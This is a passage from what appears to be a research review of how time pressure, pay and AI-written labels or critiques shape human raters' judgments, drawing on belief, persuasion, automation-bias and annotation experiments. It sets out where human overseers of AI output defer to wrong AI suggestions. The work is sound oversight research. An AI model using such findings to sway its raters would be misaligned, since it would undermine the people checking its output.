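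Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the effect of interruption on 35 students who read supposed translations from the Hopi language, such as "A twyrin is a doctor". The word "true" or "false" appeared after most of the statements. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button. In a later test, the interruption made no real difference to true statements. Students correctly identified 55 percent of them without a tone and 58 percent with one. For false statements, the figure fell from 55 to 35 percent. Students mistook 33 percent of interrupted false statements for true ones, compared with 21 percent of uninterrupted ones, though that increase was not quite statistically significant.

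Another of their experiments is closer to what a rater does with a critique. Thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged whether sentences about it were true. They had speed-read some of these sentences about ten seconds earlier, without being asked to judge them. That reading lowered their accuracy on false sentences from 83.1 to 75.5 percent and raised it on true ones from 91.6 to 95.9 percent. If the result carries over, a rater who skims a false criticism before turning to the response would be slightly more inclined to believe the criticism.

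*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), the follow-up study by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, tested decisions rather than memory. Participants read crime reports in which the color of the text marked some statements as false, and then recommended prison terms of up to 20 years. The false statements made the crime seem either worse or more excusable. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* on Read the Sequences, participants who also had to watch for the digit 5 recommended 11.15 years when the false statements were damning and 5.83 when they were excusing. Those without the extra task recommended 7.03 and 6.03 years. The false statements shifted the busy participants' recommendations by more than five years, even though the text color marked them as false.

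In a third experiment in the same study, participants faced time pressure instead of the extra task and said how much they liked a college student. Hurried participants also believed the false information. This experiment is the closest of these to rating under a deadline, and it suggests that a rater who learns that a criticism is mistaken may still give the response a lower score.

Several later experiments challenge Gilbert's explanation. One objection is that people know nothing about glarks or invented Hopi words. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated the procedure with statements about real things. When their 36 students had only weak beliefs about a topic, as with "Toothpaste contains sulfur", an interruption reduced accuracy on false statements from 55 to 45 percent. When the students had strong beliefs, as with "Soft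 soap is edible", accuracy fell from 83 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. Richter and colleagues concluded that people check statements against what they know quickly and with little effort.

The researchers also limited the time for answering. As the limit fell from about 2.4 seconds to 1.4, accuracy dropped from 90 to 69 percent for topics with strong beliefs and from 59 to 31 percent for the others. Late answers counted as errors, so these figures partly reflect missed deadlines. Knowledge still seems to offer some protection against haste. In the Versailles example, a historian might reject the weak critique at a glance. Raters working outside their field would be most at risk, and Google reportedly stopped encouraging its raters to avoid such work.

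Another objection is that Gilbert's participants were guessing when they called false statements true. Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this, and found that students who misjudged statements they had never seen called them false more often than true, and that students did not hesitate longer over interrupted statements. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, tested the objection more directly by letting some people answer "unsure". Their 82 students watched short silent clips of speakers, learned after each clip whether the speaker had lied, and later had to recall it. Among those who could answer only "truth" or "lie", a distracting tone raised the share of "truth" answers from 47 to 56 percent. Among those who could also answer "unsure", "truth" made up 48 percent of the remaining answers without the tone and 51 percent with it, which was not a significant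 difference.

Street and Kingstone argue that people who don't know whether a statement is true guess based on what is usual in the situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so "true" is normally a sensible guess, whereas police officers tend to guess that suspects are lying. A hurried rater would then accept a critique if they thought the AI was usually right and reject it otherwise, so the AI's reputation would matter. A designer could help by simply letting raters record that they don't know, which would not help if reading a critique were enough to make them believe it.

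In *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019) used a statistical model to separate what people remembered from what they guessed. With trivia statements, distraction impaired memory for both "true" and "false" feedback. With Gilbert's Hopi statements, it impaired memory only for "true" feedback, the reverse of what Gilbert's theory implies. They suggest that people store either kind of feedback when it seems useful.

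The philosopher Mandelbaum (2014) defended Gilbert's view before the last two of these studies appeared. The claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand now looks doubtful. The observation behind it has held up better, since Richter and colleagues reproduced it under the original conditions, as did Street and Kingstone. People who are distracted, know little about the subject and must choose between "true" and "false" tend to choose "true", and many raters work under similar conditions.

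### Two rival explanations

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion involves one process rather than two, in which people always reason from evidence to a conclusion and a cue is one kind of evidence. "The author is an expert, and experts are usually right" has the same form as "the treaty took effect in 1920, so delegates must have signed it earlier". In the usual experiments, information about the source was brief and came early, while the arguments were long and came later. Haste may therefore have reduced the influence of arguments only because they took more work to read.

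To test this, they made the information about the source long and complicated, and it then had more influence on people who were motivated to think, as arguments usually do. Short, simple arguments could persuade people who were not motivated. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model replied that the model had never equated cues with the source or arguments with the message, since people can scrutinize an expert's credentials as carefully as an argument. This reply is fair, but it makes the two accounts harder to tell apart.

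An experiment with raters could test Kruglanski and Thompson's single-process account against the simpler dual-process view, which holds that hurried people rely less on arguments and more on reputation. The experimenter would present the AI's past accuracy in a long table, broken down by topic, and its reason for a criticism in one short sentence. If hurried raters used the reason and ignored the table, the result would favor the single-process account. If they relied on the AI's general reputation even though the reason took less effort to use, the result would favor the dual-process view.

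According to the cost-benefit account, deferring to an AI can be reasonable because it saves the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They varied the difficulty of the mazes, how hard the AI's explanations were to use, and the money at stake. Over-reliance changed with these factors, and explanations reduced it when they made checking substantially easier than solving the maze unaided.

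At $15 an hour, two minutes of a rater's time are worth 50 cents. If the AI's critiques are right 85 percent of the time and a check always exposes a wrong one, the rater needs about 6.7 checks, at a cost of $3.33, to catch one error. Checking is therefore worth it to the rater only if accepting a wrong critique would cost them more than $3.33. If a link to the exact line in the source cuts the check to 12 seconds, that figure drops to 33 cents. A rater who skips a two-minute check may be making a sensible choice given their pay, while the developer bears the cost of the error.

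Higher pay for accuracy would not distinguish this account from dual-process theory, because both imply that motivated people check more. A better test would use a cue that raters know is uninformative. Raters could practice on critiques, with feedback, until they learn that those beginning "This is certainly wrong" are right no more often than those beginning "This appears to be wrong". They would then rate new responses, with some raters under a deadline. People who defer only to save effort should defer equally often to both wordings. If hurried raters still accepted more of the "certainly" critiques, and unhurried raters did not, then the hurried raters' deference could not be only a sensible way to save effort.

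## Experiments that put AI advice under time pressure

Psychologists studied people's deference to automated systems long before chatbots existed, often with pilots in mind. In the 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to study omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's wrong advice. A rater makes an omission error by overlooking a mistake because the AI critique doesn't list it, and a commission error by accepting a false criticism.

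Reviews by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and by Goddard and colleagues (2012) connect such errors with heavy workload, and the Goddard review also lists time pressure as a cause. Lyell and Coiera (2017) add that people with only one task also make these errors when the advice is hard to verify.

In a simulated drone task, people under time pressure relied more on an automated target detector, which helped them when the detector was highly reliable and hurt them when it was not. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that in a task of this kind, a highly reliable aid made up for some of the accuracy that people lost to time pressure, but hurried people with the aid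 also searched less of the image. They would have had fewer chances to notice when the aid was wrong.

### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people treated imaginary aliens. In each puzzle, participants had to work out the best of five medicines from an alien's symptoms and a list of rules. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine in 60 percent of puzzles, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 percent, and a wrong one in 20 percent. Each recommendation came with a short reason that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that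 matched the participant's final answer.

To create time pressure, the researchers showed a timer that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red at zero. People could keep working after that, but the researchers describe the pressure as fairly strong.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. When the recommendation came first, over-reliance was 51 percent without the timer and 56 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked under the timer kept much the same pace after it was removed. Many answers in the untimed blocks therefore came from people who were still hurrying, which may have hidden part of the effect. If raters behave the same way, those used to five-minute tasks might not check more carefully just because a developer removes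 the limit.

To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it.

| | Over-reliance, no timer → timer | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer → timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 |
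| No recommendation | – | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 |

Over-reliance rose significantly, by 18 points, when the recommendation came first (p = 0.008). It rose by 8 points when people answered first, an increase the researchers describe as marginal.

The average score fell by only three points, because the recommendation was inferior or wrong in just 40 percent of puzzles. An 18-point rise on those puzzles affects about 7 in every 100 puzzles overall, and an inferior medicine still earned half a point. A developer who looked only at average scores might conclude that the timer was harmless.

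Some of the 18 points may not be adoption. People without any recommendation also did much worse under the timer, so hurried people would probably have chosen some of the inferior medicines on their own. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often the unaided group picked the medicine that the AI would have recommended, so we can't separate these mistakes from adoption. At least part of the increase is likely to be adoption, though, because mistakes that people would have made alone should raise over-reliance in both display groups, and it rose more than twice as much among those who saw the recommendation first.

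People took longer when they answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. At the timed speeds in the table, a person would get through about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the recommendation first, scoring about 22 points, and about 22 puzzles when answering first, scoring about 17. An employer who pays for volume would prefer to show the recommendation first, even though people then repeat more of the AI's mistakes.

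### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The puzzle solvers were members of the public with no experience of the task, whereas *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds.

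The average weight pathologists gave the AI's figure rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (one-tailed p = 0.005). The change is small in practice. If the AI's figure is 30 points from a pathologist's own, an extra weight of 0.06 moves the final estimate by less than two points.

Even this small rise may not be entirely due to reliance on the AI. The researchers calculated the weight as

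|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|),

which treats any change between the two rounds as possible influence. Suppose a pathologist says 40 percent after a hurried first look and 60 percent after a hurried second look, while the AI's figure is 70. The weight is 20 / (20 + 10), or 0.67, even if they paid no attention to the AI. If haste makes people's estimates less consistent from one round to the next, the average weight can rise for that reason alone.

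Rosbach and colleagues had also expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, which in this experiment means accepting the AI's wrong figure more readily when it is close to one's own wrong estimate. They measured the bias with a coefficient that relates the final estimate's distance from the AI's figure to the initial estimate's distance from it. The coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, and they concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken the bias. But for a person who always moves a fixed share w of the way toward the AI's figure, this coefficient is 1 − w. The fall could therefore just mean that hurried pathologists moved further toward the AI's figure, whether or not it was close to their own estimate.

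### An assistant that people can choose to consult

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to look at AI advice. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A chatbot next to each puzzle gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned which answer it gave, using hidden instructions.

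Shaw and Nave's first study had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The 80 percent figure overstates adoption, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of puzzles right, while those with access to a faulty chatbot, whether or not they used it, got 31.5 percent right. Copying the chatbot's answer in about 59 percent of consultations would explain this drop, assuming the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. That is still a high rate for an experiment without a time limit.

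The second study added the clock. Of 485 people, about half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had unlimited time.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Correct advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Faulty advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Puzzles solved without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Under time pressure, people consulted the chatbot slightly less often and followed its faulty answers about as often as before. Shaw and Nave had predicted that they would rely on it more. Adherence to correct advice fell more than adherence to faulty advice, as one would expect if haste makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

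The time limit may have affected these figures. People had to open the chat, ask a question, read the reply and type an answer within 30 seconds, and Shaw and Nave counted unfinished puzzles as incorrect. If they also counted these puzzles as cases of not following the advice, people who finished could have followed it more often than the figures show. At the extreme, if unfinished puzzles explain the entire fall in how often people followed correct advice, those who finished in time would have followed faulty advice about 86 percent of the time. The study therefore doesn't rule out an effect of haste.

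A comparison with unaided answers avoids part of this difficulty, because unfinished puzzles count as wrong in those answers too. By this measure, among people who used the chatbot at least twice, a faulty chatbot did about the same damage with or without time pressure. It reduced the odds of a correct answer to 0.28 times the unaided odds with time pressure and 0.25 times without it.

In the third study, money and feedback made a much larger difference than time pressure had. Some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, though they still followed more than half. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers (92.2 percent, compared with 87.6 percent).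 The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the money and how much from the feedback, which would have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong. Raters seldom get such feedback, since developers often have no correct answer to give them.

In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, Shaw cautioned in an interview with Dolan (2026) that showing people an AI's answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult it. This matters for oversight because a rater whose screen already displays a label or critique spends no time getting it, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants spent part of their 30 seconds doing so.

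### When following the AI is reasonable

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect of time in an experiment where the advice was always visible. The 47 participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. After 15 practice cases, they judged 36 students with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions to see whether participants would notice. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

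Participants disagreed with 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25 seconds. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so each percentage is based on 94 answers. The confidence interval for the trend is wide, implying that the extra 15 seconds raised disagreement by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

Rastogi and colleagues interpret the result as anchoring bias, which people need time to overcome. Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* that participants who followed the AI were sensibly trusting what the researchers had told them. The researchers had said that the AI was 85 percent accurate and had chosen practice cases to match, but only 58 percent of its predictions in the test itself were right.

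A calculation supports this. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time alone, believes that the AI is right 85 percent of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. When the two disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.85 × 0.40) / (0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.79.

The person should normally switch. If the AI is actually also right only 60 percent of the time, the same formula gives 0.50, and switching is no better than tossing a coin. If the participants made a mistake, it was to believe what the experimenters told them about the AI's accuracy.

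Collins is right that following the AI is not in itself evidence of a bias. His argument explains why people followed the AI at all, but not why they did so more often when they had less time, since everyone had heard the same 85 percent. He also questions the effect of time on statistical grounds, because the result barely reaches significance, the researchers had not committed to an analysis in advance, and they did not publish their data.

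Collins also points out that the AI outperforms people in most such tasks, and that people lose accuracy by departing from its advice too often. This is a good argument for using the AI's labels directly rather than paying people to confirm them.

### The stage at which time runs short

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave participants tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating quantities. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The researchers separately limited the time for the first answer and the time for considering the suggestion. Participants were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to consider it. The effect of limiting the time before the first answer depended on the task.

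Hua and colleagues limited only the time before the first answer. Their 129 participants saw two photographs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. After the photographs disappeared, participants saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time. Its decisions improved participants' accuracy at every viewing time, and most when they had seen the faces only briefly. But when the system was wrong, it made them less accurate at every viewing time.

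Hua and colleagues interpret this pattern as greater reliance under time pressure, but the larger improvement would occur even if people's tendency to defer did not change. In the copying model from the section on measurement, the gain from advice is s(a − h). If people copy a system that is 92.3 percent accurate half the time, they gain about 6 points when their own accuracy is 80 percent and about 11 points when it is 70 percent. The evidence is also less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In an earlier experiment, also preregistered, that used an easier set of faces, the differences were in the expected direction but not significant.

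Experiments on luggage screening, in which people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray, also suggest that the order of advice and inspection matters. When an automated system gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure made people less accurate with or without its help. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only among people without the system's help. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with the system mostly did worse than the system alone.

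Hurried people may tend to keep the answer they already have, which would explain many of these results. In Cao's experiment they already had their own answer, and having little time to consider the AI's suggestion made them less likely to change it. In the alien puzzles that showed the recommendation first, the answer they already had was the AI's. After seeing a pair of faces for two seconds, people may hardly have had an answer of their own to keep. With the optional chatbot, getting the AI's answer took time, and haste did not increase their use of it.

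No experiment has tested this explanation by varying both the order and the stage at which time runs short. If the explanation is correct, haste should increase adoption most in the ordinary rating interface, where the AI draft appears with the item.

### How much haste adds to adoption

In the experiments with puzzles and student records, participants given the most time still gave the same answer as the AI in 33 to 75 percent of cases where its advice was wrong or inferior. When they had less time, the change in this share ranged from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 19. These figures include errors that people would have made without the AI, so they do not measure adoption alone, but much of the agreement with bad advice was clearly present even when people did not have to hurry.

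The larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because it included people who saw no AI prediction. Its 479 participants were again asked to predict students' results. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who didn't see its prediction were right 61.8 percent of the time. People who saw the prediction and had the same 25-second limit were right 37.5 percent of the time. Two other groups that saw it had about 18 seconds on average and were right 36.2 and 36.4 percent of the time. Seeing the AI's wrong prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and having roughly seven fewer seconds lowered it by about one more.

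Some participants were also told whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and had more time when it was low. Their accuracy on the same cases rose to 43.8 percent. The experiment had no group that saw the confidence labels without the change in timing, so it is unclear whether the labels would have worked on their own. But extra time without the labels had barely helped, so people may need a reason to spend it on checking.

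Differences between people may matter at least as much as time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants into a half that over-relied on the AI more and a half that over-relied less. People's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the next ten, with and without the timer. Even under time pressure, the half that over-relied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and the unaided participants. The other half did not outperform both in either condition. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under the timer, people who over-relied more scored 55 percent when the recommendation came first and 70 percent when they had to answer before seeing it.

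Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who over-relied on AI advice in the alien puzzles. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow faulty advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In their second study, trust was again associated with following the chatbot, and the 30-second limit did not noticeably change this. An average adoption rate may therefore combine raters who check most drafts with others who accept nearly all of them. Shorter time limits might not affect both groups in the same way.

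### From these tasks to rating AI output

None of these participants judged an AI system's output to train or test it. No published experiment appears to have varied the time limit while people used AI-written critiques or labels to judge another AI's answers. How far the existing results apply to overseers depends on how similar their tasks are to the ones studied.

The time pressure in these experiments is probably comparable to that on a rater with five minutes to check a response, even though the tasks are much shorter. Swaroop's hurried participants spent about 54 percent as long on each puzzle as those without a timer when the recommendation was on the screen. In the student task, the shortest limit was 40 percent of the longest. At the average pace of the unaided raters in the DeepMind experiment, a five-sentence response would take about 12 minutes to check, so a rater with five minutes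 would have about 42 percent of that time.

AI advice is usually harder to check in rating work than it was in the alien puzzles. The puzzle solvers had everything they needed on the screen, and the AI's reason pointed to a rule they could look up in seconds. A rater who wants to check a date or a quotation has to leave the page and find a reliable source. The automation research suggests that people make more errors when advice is hard to verify, so raters may adopt more of the AI's advice than the puzzle solvers did. The pathologists' task resembles rating in a different way, since they had to make a judgment they couldn't prove from what was on the screen.

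Bad advice was also unusually common. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and Swaroop's simulated AI gave inferior or wrong advice on 40 percent of puzzles. By comparison, the DeepMind assistant was wrong on about 12 percent of sentences. Raters who see fewer bad drafts have fewer chances to learn that they should check, and more reason to think checking wastes time.

Participants in these experiments mostly saw a single recommended answer, which they could copy at a glance. Raters can copy a pre-annotated label in the same way, so the results apply more readily to labels than to critiques. A critique takes time to read, and a hurried rater might accept its verdict without reading the reasoning, or skip the critique altogether.

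The experiments also differ from paid rating work in duration and pay. Most participants worked for less than an hour for a largely fixed payment. In the student task they could not finish early, so they lost nothing by thinking for the full 25 seconds. A rater paid by the task earns less per hour with every extra minute of checking, and may work that way for months. It is reasonable to expect more adoption under those terms, but none of the experiments tested the combined effect of pay by the task and a time limit.

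A direct test would need four groups of raters judging the same AI responses, each with or without an AI critique and with or without a deadline. The group with a deadline and no critique would show how hurried raters judge unaided. Rastogi and colleagues lacked this baseline because they tested unaided people only at the longest time limit.

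## AI-suggested labels: how often annotators accept them

In a recorded discussion about the pandemic, a New York resident praises a place called Phipps for its children's activities and for getting people jobs. A language model suggests the label "Employers", which applies when speakers mention their workplace as a factor in health decisions. An annotator sees the passage, the suggestion and a list of checkboxes, and can tick "Employers" or leave it empty if they decide the speaker says nothing about a workplace or a health decision. If three of five annotators tick it, the dataset records "Employers" as the human label. Someone who uses the data later can't tell whether any of the five would have thought of the label without the suggestion.

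Most pre-annotation follows these steps, and projects commonly count the result as human work. For example, in a public comparison of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, assessors edited machine-drafted lists of facts that a good answer should contain. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) calls this evaluation "fully manual".

### Labeling conversations with a model's suggestions

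The Phipps passage comes from an experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 passages from the New York discussions, choosing from 20 labels. One group worked unaided. A second saw GPT-4's labels as text under the passage, headed "Suggested tags". A third saw the same text with "from AI" added, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options.

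The researchers measured what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose, depending on how many of the five had to agree.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting the suggestions in advance produced the highest rate of full agreement, 38 percent. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

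Majority votes exaggerate the change in individual behavior, which we can estimate from the same table. Adding the shares of suggested labels chosen by at least one, two, three, four and five annotators gives the average number of annotators who chose each label, and dividing by five gives the share an average annotator chose. Schroeder and colleagues don't report the shares for at least one and at least two annotators, but both must lie between the share for at least three and 100 percent. An average annotator therefore chose 30 to 54 percent of GPT-4's labels without seeing the suggestions and 65 to 78 percent after seeing them. If the suggestions never stopped annotators from choosing a label they would have chosen unaided, annotators adopted between a quarter and two thirds of the suggested labels they would otherwise have left out.

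The researchers recommended 20 to 30 minutes for a set of about 20 passages, and annotators took 35 minutes on average. Annotators can therefore accept AI-suggested labels this often even when nobody rushes them.

The suggestions also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. Researchers often score a labeling model by its F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the human reference, and recall is the share of the reference's labels that the model found. The score is

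F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and a perfect match gives 1. If a model applies a label to 20 passages, people apply it to 10, and six passages are in both sets, then precision is 0.30, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.40.

GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, although its labels were the same both times. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows that majority voting can itself raise agreement between models and people, but voting doesn't explain this increase, because Schroeder and colleagues applied the same three-of-five rule to both groups.

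The effect varied between labels. For passages about trust in community organizations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. For discussion of life after the pandemic, where GPT-4 and the unaided annotators already agreed well, it stayed at 0.81. By majority vote, unaided annotators found only four passages in which people based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators who had seen the suggestions found 19. A health department that used the second set of labels would think this motive was nearly five times as common as one that used the first.

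Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels averaged 66 to 79 seconds per passage, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators, though the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted annotators felt that they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but they failed comprehension checks about as often as unaided annotators. These checks used passages on which nearly all of an earlier group had agreed, so they would catch someone who wasn't reading but probably not someone who deferred to GPT-4 on the ambiguous passages.

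The suggestions may mostly have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 to consider. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), an annotation project that shows people the model's labels only after they have given their own, an expert re-examined texts on which annotators and a language model had disagreed. The annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly, but for many labels they had missed about half the cases. That is probably a larger share than they missed overall, since the expert looked only at disagreements.

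Reminders probably don't explain everything in the New York experiment, because annotators moved toward whichever model's suggestions they saw. When another group received suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models often suggested different labels, scoring only 0.62 against each other. Each group of annotators ended up much closer to the model it saw than the models were to each other. No expert judged the suggestions, so we can't say how much of the increase came from better labels.

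### The same annotators with and without suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues compared different groups of people, whereas Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same annotators work alone in the first round and correct a language model's pre-annotations in the second. The annotators labeled social media comments about the housing market for the writer's level of concern, the causes of high prices, and what the writer thought would make matters better or worse.

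Annotators agreed much more in the second, pre-annotated round, and they used the labels in different proportions and combinations than in the first. The model's labels did not change in a similar way between rounds, which suggests that the comments had not changed much. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation reduces the differences in perspective that make it worth asking several people. However, the unaided round always came first, so practice may account for some of the added agreement.

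### Trained judges of AI answers

One comparison, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), involved overseers in the strict sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had trained these judges to check AI-written answers. For each sentence, a judge read the passage the AI had cited and decided whether it supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all.

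Judges who worked from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o on 56 percent of sentences, compared with 72 percent for judges who saw GPT-4o's label first. If the sentences were equally difficult, the judges who saw the labels adopted a little over a third of those they would otherwise have disagreed with (16 of the 44 percentage points). This estimate is rough because the two conditions covered different topics.

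Judges seem to have deferred to GPT-4o mainly on borderline cases. The share of sentences that both marked as partly supported rose from 12 percent when judges labeled from scratch to 19 percent when they were shown GPT-4o's label. The most extreme disagreement, in which GPT-4o marked full support and the judge marked none, did not become rarer (5.9 percent from scratch and 6.3 percent with the label shown).

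Deferring may have made the judges more accurate. An independent person re-examined 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the judges without seeing either label, and agreed with GPT-4o on slightly more than half and with the original judge on about a third. Some judges had overlooked supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. But Thakur and colleagues rechecked only disagreements, so they would have missed any wrong label that a judge adopted from GPT-4o.

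### Checking figures that have a right answer

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, written rules settled which figures counted, so annotators' answers could be marked right or wrong. The researchers wrote the supposed AI figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers scored participants on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

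Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, both incorrect and correct. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues emphasize that these participants accepted more incorrect figures, which they attribute to the extra effort. The participants who had to type had slightly higher raw accuracy, at 68 percent compared with 66, but the groups' accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent.

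Effort may not be the only reason. People who have to find the right value must look at the table again, and may discover that the AI's figure was correct. Others may suspect an error but give up when they can't find the right value. This result suggests that overseers who must write a justification only when they disagree with an AI would disagree less often, but it doesn't show that their judgments would be worse overall.

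The early errors had no measurable effect on how people treated the later figures, perhaps because many participants didn't notice them. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task, made no difference either. Shaw and Nave did find an effect of rewards on people solving puzzles, but they paid for every correct answer and told people immediately whether they were right. Beck and colleagues suggest that their participants may already have been doing their best, or may have thought the bonus too small or too hard to win.

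Participants' attitudes toward AI and automation mattered more. Among those surveyed about these attitudes at least a week earlier, the more skeptical accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

The skeptics' advantage in accuracy may depend on the unusually high number of errors. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have been right 57 percent of the time. In an invented example, a skeptic accepts 30 percent of wrong figures and rejects 30 percent of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40 percent and rejects 20 percent. At this experiment's error rate, the skeptic would be right 70 percent of the time and the enthusiast 69 percent. If only 12 percent of the figures were wrong, as with the DeepMind assistant, the skeptic would still be at 70 percent but the enthusiast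 would reach 78. The skeptic would catch a larger share of the AI's errors in both cases, so a developer who hires people for that purpose might still prefer skeptics.

After adjustment for other characteristics, people who took longer caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer gave hurried annotators more time.

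The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, almost as many as the apparent typing mistakes (82 percent) and far more than the errors in applying the accounting rules (31 percent). Only 21 percent accepted a correct figure that depended on a distinction between two accounting methods, though nearly everyone would have accepted it if they had simply trusted the AI. On the hardest tables, lack of knowledge seems to explain their mistakes better than deference does.

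### A better result in translation

Pre-annotation has worked better in evaluating machine translation, where professional translators mark errors in a text and score its quality. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used a program based on GPT-4 to highlight likely errors in German translations. Translators could delete, change or add highlights, and then chose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

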